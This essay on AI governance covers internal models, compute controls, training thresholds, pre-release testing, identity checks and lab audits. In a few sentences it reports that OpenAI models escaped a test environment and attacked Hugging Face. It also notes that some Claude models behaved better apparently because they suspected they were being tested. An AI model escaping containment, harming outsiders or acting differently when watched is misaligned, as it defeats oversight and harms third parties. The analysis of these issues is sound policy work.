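The first users of a frontier model are usually the people who built it, because a developer can give its own staff access without going through an app store or cloud company. Their use of the model can affect people who have never heard of it.

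Mythos is the best-documented example from 2026 of a developer withholding a model from the public, although Anthropic shared it with some outsiders. By June it had found 23,019 issues in software, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). Anyone who uses that software benefits once its maintainers fix the flaws. But Anthropic chose which organisations could search their own systems first, and everybody else had to wait. That head start would have been just as useful to attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got a model of the same class less than three months after the first partners got access.

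The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment, and at least one of them was unreleased. Hugging Face hadn't signed up to use the unreleased model and couldn't have tested it beforehand. When a public model misbehaves, thousands of customers may notice and compare what they saw, but when an internal model does, outsiders depend on the developer to notice and tell them, or on the victim to work it out.

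Internal models also help build their successors. If a laboratory's best model speeds up its research, the laboratory benefits even without selling access to it. Outsiders who test only public models may underestimate what the laboratory can do and how quickly it is improving. Keeping a model internal can still be the safer choice, as when Anthropic held back Mythos while it worked on safeguards, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether safety was the reason.

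Outsiders can rarely stop a developer's staff from using its models, but the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable and Mythos. Jimmy Goodrich, an export control specialist at the University of California, complained that this stopped even Canadian and British staff from doing research and development.

### Can a company gain control through distribution alone?

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, had customers but no frontier model. By June 2026 its gross margin had fallen from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent because of what it paid for models. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that the margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3. Harvey could replace its supplier because it had its own relationship with its customers and an open-weight model to switch to.

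Cursor used its position in a similar way. It estimated that building a web browser entirely with GPT-5.5 would cost a little over $10,000. Splitting the job between its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Cursor still sent some of the work to closed developers, but it chose which tasks they got. SpaceX later paid $60 billion for the company, which suggests that its audience was very valuable.

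Distribution therefore gives the most control when several suppliers offer models of similar quality. If one laboratory had a model far ahead of every other, Harvey's customers would ask for it, and the laboratory could set its own price or sell to lawyers directly. Apple would be in a stronger position than Harvey because phones are harder to replace than a website, but it would also have fewer choices.

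Opening an app or an API to more people doesn't change who runs the model, so in that respect the openness is cosmetic. Customers can adapt a hosted model only in the ways the host permits, and publishing its system prompt doesn't give them any new ones. Reaching more users helps a company build the next frontier model by bringing in money and records of what users want, but it doesn't replace chips or skilled staff. A laboratory that uses its best model internally gets the model's help with research before anyone else does.

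Whoever controls the channels to a model has the most say over who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic decide this for their closed models, but the US government can overrule them. With open weights, each host decides whom it serves, and users it turns away can look for another host. Apple and Harvey can choose what their own users get, but they can't force OpenAI or Anthropic to release a model or prevent either company from selling it elsewhere.

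## Where can oversight take hold?

The US government could cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within hours, but not to Kimi K3, because anyone can download it. To judge an oversight measure, we need to know who it affects, when it applies, how people can avoid it, and whether it still works once a model's weights are public.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | When it applies | Easiest way around it | Once weights are public |
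|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales and rentals | Anyone who needs many chips | Before training | Smuggling, renting through a front company | Can limit large hosts but not small users |
| Training thresholds | Developers of large models | During training and at release | Training more efficiently | Bind the developer but not people with copies |
| Testing before release | Developers that cooperate | Shortly before release | Declining to take part | Too late to prevent the release |
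| Identity checks | Customers of clouds and hosts | At sign-up and during use | False names, foreign hosts, one's own server | Work only for hosted copies |
| Audits inside laboratories | Developers and their internal models | Continuously | Moving or mislabelling work | Cover the next model but not existing copies |

### Can regulators keep track of chips?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons to start with compute. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and use a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can refuse to sell them to a particular buyer. Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and hours. Only a few companies make the chips and the machines used to make them. By comparison, a trained model is hard to detect or measure, and anyone with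 a copy can pass it on.

These properties are clearest when a developer owns its data centre. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that most AI development took place on rented chips. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not who is renting the chips or what the tenant is training.

The owner of a rented cluster has billing records, which measure chip-hours far better than a satellite can. It can also cut off access by ending the lease, which a chip seller can't do after a sale. Renting makes compute harder to observe from outside but easier to control, as long as the owner cooperates. That cooperation can't be taken for granted when the data centre is in another country. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, as saying that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand. The US licensing rule of November 2026 covers such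 rentals, but enforcing it requires finding out who is behind each tenant.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters to the government and required cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international chip registry, chips with limits on how many can work together, and training runs that need approval from several parties. They acknowledge that some of these ideas still need basic research.

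Controls on chips are much less effective when a model's weights are public. Kimi K3 runs on 24 H100s, and computing power equivalent to about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025. A regulator might monitor companies that serve the model to millions of people, but it couldn't monitor every group of 24 chips.

### What should a training threshold count?

Lawmakers want to identify dangerous models before anyone has tested them, and developers can estimate training compute in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the results should help determine which safety measures the developer must take.

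California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must disclose how it manages risks if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law also requires transparency and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and the EU has no revenue test.

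Most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, fell below California's training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The law still covers a developer that also has a larger model, but it doesn't require transparency reports for the smaller ones. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on this threshold alone for leaving the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's models carried out, outside regulation. He admits that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so outsiders can't confirm his explanation.

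Kimi K3 illustrates the difference between the two thresholds. Moonshot hasn't given a training total that would settle the matter, but suppose it used 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That would put K3's pretraining just above the EU threshold but at only an eighth of California's.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers now rely more on distillation and synthetic data, and compute-based rules often don't count the compute used for these. A student model trained with little compute can therefore benefit from a teacher that took much more to train.

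Better methods also make any fixed compute threshold outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

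### Would a lower threshold hurt small developers?

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering the US threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The rules would cover only developers above that threshold that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

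David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure suggests his estimate is far too high for most of its own models. The financial test in the June proposal would also exempt most small companies.

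Sacks's better point is that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch too many models on its own. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. A regulator couldn't examine all of them closely, so a second test seems necessary.

Revenue is a poor second test for open models, though, because a company could release dangerous weights while earning almost nothing, and nobody could recall them. A capability test would address this directly, and Anthropic says such a test may eventually make sense.

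### Could inspectors verify a limit on training?

International agreements to slow AI would depend even more on measuring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN argues that if frontier models take less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long.

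A reply on the same page is less pessimistic. The strongest Claude models may have taken around 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and newer methods might reduce that to 10^26. That would still occupy 100,000 H100s for a month, which is hard to hide. But training runs would soon become easier to hide if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year.

Training compute limits could be set much lower from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and get them approved. The ban would cover K2-Horizon's largest model, which is below the frontier. A single eight-chip server could reach 10^22 FLOP in about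 36 days, so inspectors might have to question organizations such as hospitals about how they use their own servers.

### Who gets to test a model before release?

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. After what happened to Fable, a developer has good reason to cooperate even if it can legally refuse.

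The arrangement covers closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish it, and that its text explicitly says it must not be read as restricting open models after their release. This leaves out open models, for which early testing matters most because developers can't fix or withdraw downloaded copies.

Joseph Hoefer, a policy consultant quoted by Axios, replied that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3. He is probably right about Chinese developers, which have little reason to seek the US government's approval. But Meta and Amazon also publish weights, and the government could ask to test their models before release.

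### Why did the US government drop its plans for a ban?

Some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 they considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. They also considered a security warning and an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these efforts.

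K3 revived the idea in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, senior officials discussed three main options: sanctions, the blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

The blacklist might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. A source told Axios that it would effectively cut off American access to the models. But Just Security notes that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf had integrated Z.ai's models even though the company was already on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Hugging Face also ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 during its July emergency.

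A ban on cloud hosting would have affected more people, because few K3 users own a server large enough to run it. Companies with their own copy and hosts in other countries could have continued to run it. Sanctions would also have put American hosts' agreements with Moonshot at risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security, according to The Decoder. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and help defend computer systems. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials hadn't expected tough measures before President Xi's visit in September anyway.

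Both sides had money at stake. Cheap open models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Both sides' commercial motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that the security concerns are false.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of that evidence. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request the centre made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. This matters for people who use the model as released, but a determined attacker could remove the safeguards from any open model. The security company CrowdStrike found a problem that is more worrying for ordinary users. DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more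 likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, and running the model on one's own server wouldn't prevent that.

Just Security's article proposes testing Chinese models publicly, then setting standards, and only then restricting models that fail. To restrict them, the government could use the same powers it used to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. The article estimates that $60 million a year would give the centre enough capacity for regular testing. Once a model is released, published tests can't stop an attacker who has a copy, but they still help hospitals and cloud companies decide which models to avoid.

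### Would releasing models in stages help?

Tiered release is a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it private. Vetted users might get the model first, then the public through a monitored API, with the weights released last or never. Anthropic's Project Glasswing worked this way, but with no weights released. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages during 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November. By August, two researchers at Brown University had published their own model the same size as the largest.

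Holding back weights is useful only until someone else releases an equally capable model. If one company waits six months and a competitor releases an equal model after three, defenders gain only three months. Staged release therefore works best when all the leading developers agree to it, or when one developer's model has a dangerous ability that others are far from matching. It suits cybersecurity better than most fields because open models are further behind there.

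Opponents of restriction argue that regulators should consider only the extra danger a release creates. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes this case by comparing open models with the tools attackers already have. This is a good argument against banning a model when equally capable ones are already available. It is weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because regulators may not understand the danger until after the release. Waiting a few months would delay the benefits to legitimate users, but releasing the model too early could do permanent damage.

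### What can identity checks achieve?

Banks must identify their customers, and Sastry and colleagues propose similar rules for companies that rent out compute. These companies would also report very large computing jobs to the government. If a regulator traced a harmful model to one of them, the company could shut the model down and identify the customer.

Such checks are easiest to justify for large training runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days, and renting the chips would cost roughly $21 million at $3 per chip-hour. Few customers spend that much, so a cloud company could investigate each one without troubling its other customers. A customer could split the work among several cloud companies or use a front company, but splitting it would slow the training.

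Checks on people who only use a model would affect far more customers. Running Kimi K3 costs about $72 an hour, and an API customer might spend a few dollars. A host that demanded passports from everyone would collect a lot of private information, and a determined user could still borrow someone else's account. The host could instead check only customers who want weaker safeguards or unusually heavy use. If the model's weights are open, anyone the host rejected could go to a less careful one.

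Better identity checks would have made the June 2026 order less disruptive for Americans. They might also have made the government more willing to issue such orders in future, because fewer American customers would have complained.

### What should outsiders measure inside a laboratory?

Rules that apply at release don't cover models a developer uses only internally. 机器之心 reported that in November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's combined index, while its best released model scored 179.4. Outsiders need access to the laboratory to learn what such a model can do or how much it is speeding up research.

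Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. AI's share of research is the hardest of these to define. A lab can easily count the lines of code AI writes, but choosing a good experiment may matter more than writing thousands of lines.

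OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead. Laboratories would adopt common limits on how far the loss could fall and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss is a useful research tool but has drawbacks as a limit.

机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument lists three problems with basing a limit on pretraining loss. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A laboratory could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But Kaplan acknowledges that the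 largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it suspected a test.

### Would limits on research compute work?

Tadepalli argues that his analysis of Anthropic's acceleration favours rules that restrict R&D compute. By his figures, if a rule had kept that compute on its old trend, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of about 1.5 (1.33 × 1.14) instead of 1.9. This assumes that the company couldn't have found another way to use its AI researchers, so the rule's real effect might have been smaller.

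Dean and Larsen explain how outsiders could check compliance with such a rule. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and which model and data it used. It would then classify work that could make models more capable, and might publish the totals every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of its other projects, perhaps 30, and an outside auditor would verify the whole disclosure. In their example, work on capabilities takes 66 per cent of compute without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one.

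The classification is difficult because a safety experiment can also improve a model. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities. A company might still mislabel projects or move them to outside compute. Customers' privacy settings can also prevent auditors from reading some conversations. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

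Six per cent of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was about 71,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in around six weeks. An audit accurate to 6 per cent could confirm that a company had shifted most of its research, but it couldn't rule out a hidden frontier training run.

### Who will audit the auditors?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

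Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and to see its unredacted risk reports. Evaluators could publish their disagreements with the developer. In high-stakes cases, the government might assign evaluators at random so developers couldn't choose the most lenient one.

Anthropic later circulated a weaker draft bill, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or a licence. The lawyer Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. After the draft leaked in October, Anthropic said it would revise some of the language and suggested that later proposals would address other criticisms.

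A heavily redacted audit can still be useful to the public. In its work at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know how far they have to trust METR. They would know more if several evaluators with different funders could see the same evidence. Anthropic plans to give access to more than one organisation.

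*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that combines risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's. It also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. The delay is evidence of good intentions, but it is voluntary and Anthropic can end it at any time.

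An audit can't stop a dangerous model unless the auditors or a regulator have the power to block it. Anthropic's June framework offered several options for enforcement, including fines and bans on further releases. The October draft would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have had to consider the harm from blocking it. Hashim cites a critic's complaint that the court wouldn't have to consider the harm from allowing the model. After the sudden order against Fable, it is reasonable to want a judge involved, but the judge should weigh both kinds of harm.

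### Can governments spread control more widely?

Public compute would let people outside the large companies do more AI research. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law calls for a public computing cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would have cost about $340 million at 2022 prices and could repeat K2-Horizon's pretraining in about six days. Researchers could use it to test developers' claims and train good models below the frontier, but it would have less than a hundredth of OpenAI's estimated compute. Officials would also have to decide which projects got time on the cluster.

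Competition law can stop powerful companies from buying rivals or shutting them out, as in the US ruling against Google's exclusive deals. Partnerships are harder to police because a cloud company can strongly influence a developer without buying it. In March 2025, the UK's competition authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law because Microsoft hadn't taken control of the company. New rules could require cloud companies to give developers longer notice before cancelling their leases, which would reduce the cloud companies' leverage without forcing anyone to sell a data centre.

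Competition law could also hinder safety agreements. If rival laboratories agree to slow down, customers may get fewer or more expensive products, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. That may be one reason Pachocki proposed that each company adopt the common limits individually. A government could exempt safety agreements, but it would have to make sure companies didn't use the exemption to protect their profits.

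To test closed models, independent researchers need permission as well as enough compute. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and other researchers proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Open weights give researchers more secure access, because the developer can't withdraw it from someone whose results it dislikes.

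The most effective restrictions give somebody a great deal of power. A government that can withhold chips from a dangerous project can also withhold them from a political opponent. Licensing might keep reckless developers out, but it might also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. To limit this danger, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing controls regularly and adding procedural safeguards. Limits as low as MIRI's would be hard to reconcile with leaving small-scale computing alone.

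Publishing test results is safer in this respect because several institutes can do it and none of them can switch off a model. Orders to block a model need stronger safeguards. Different people could run the tests, issue the order and hear the appeal, with a deadline of a few days in an emergency. Under this system, the Commerce Department would at least have had to explain its concern about Fable to a judge, in private if necessary.
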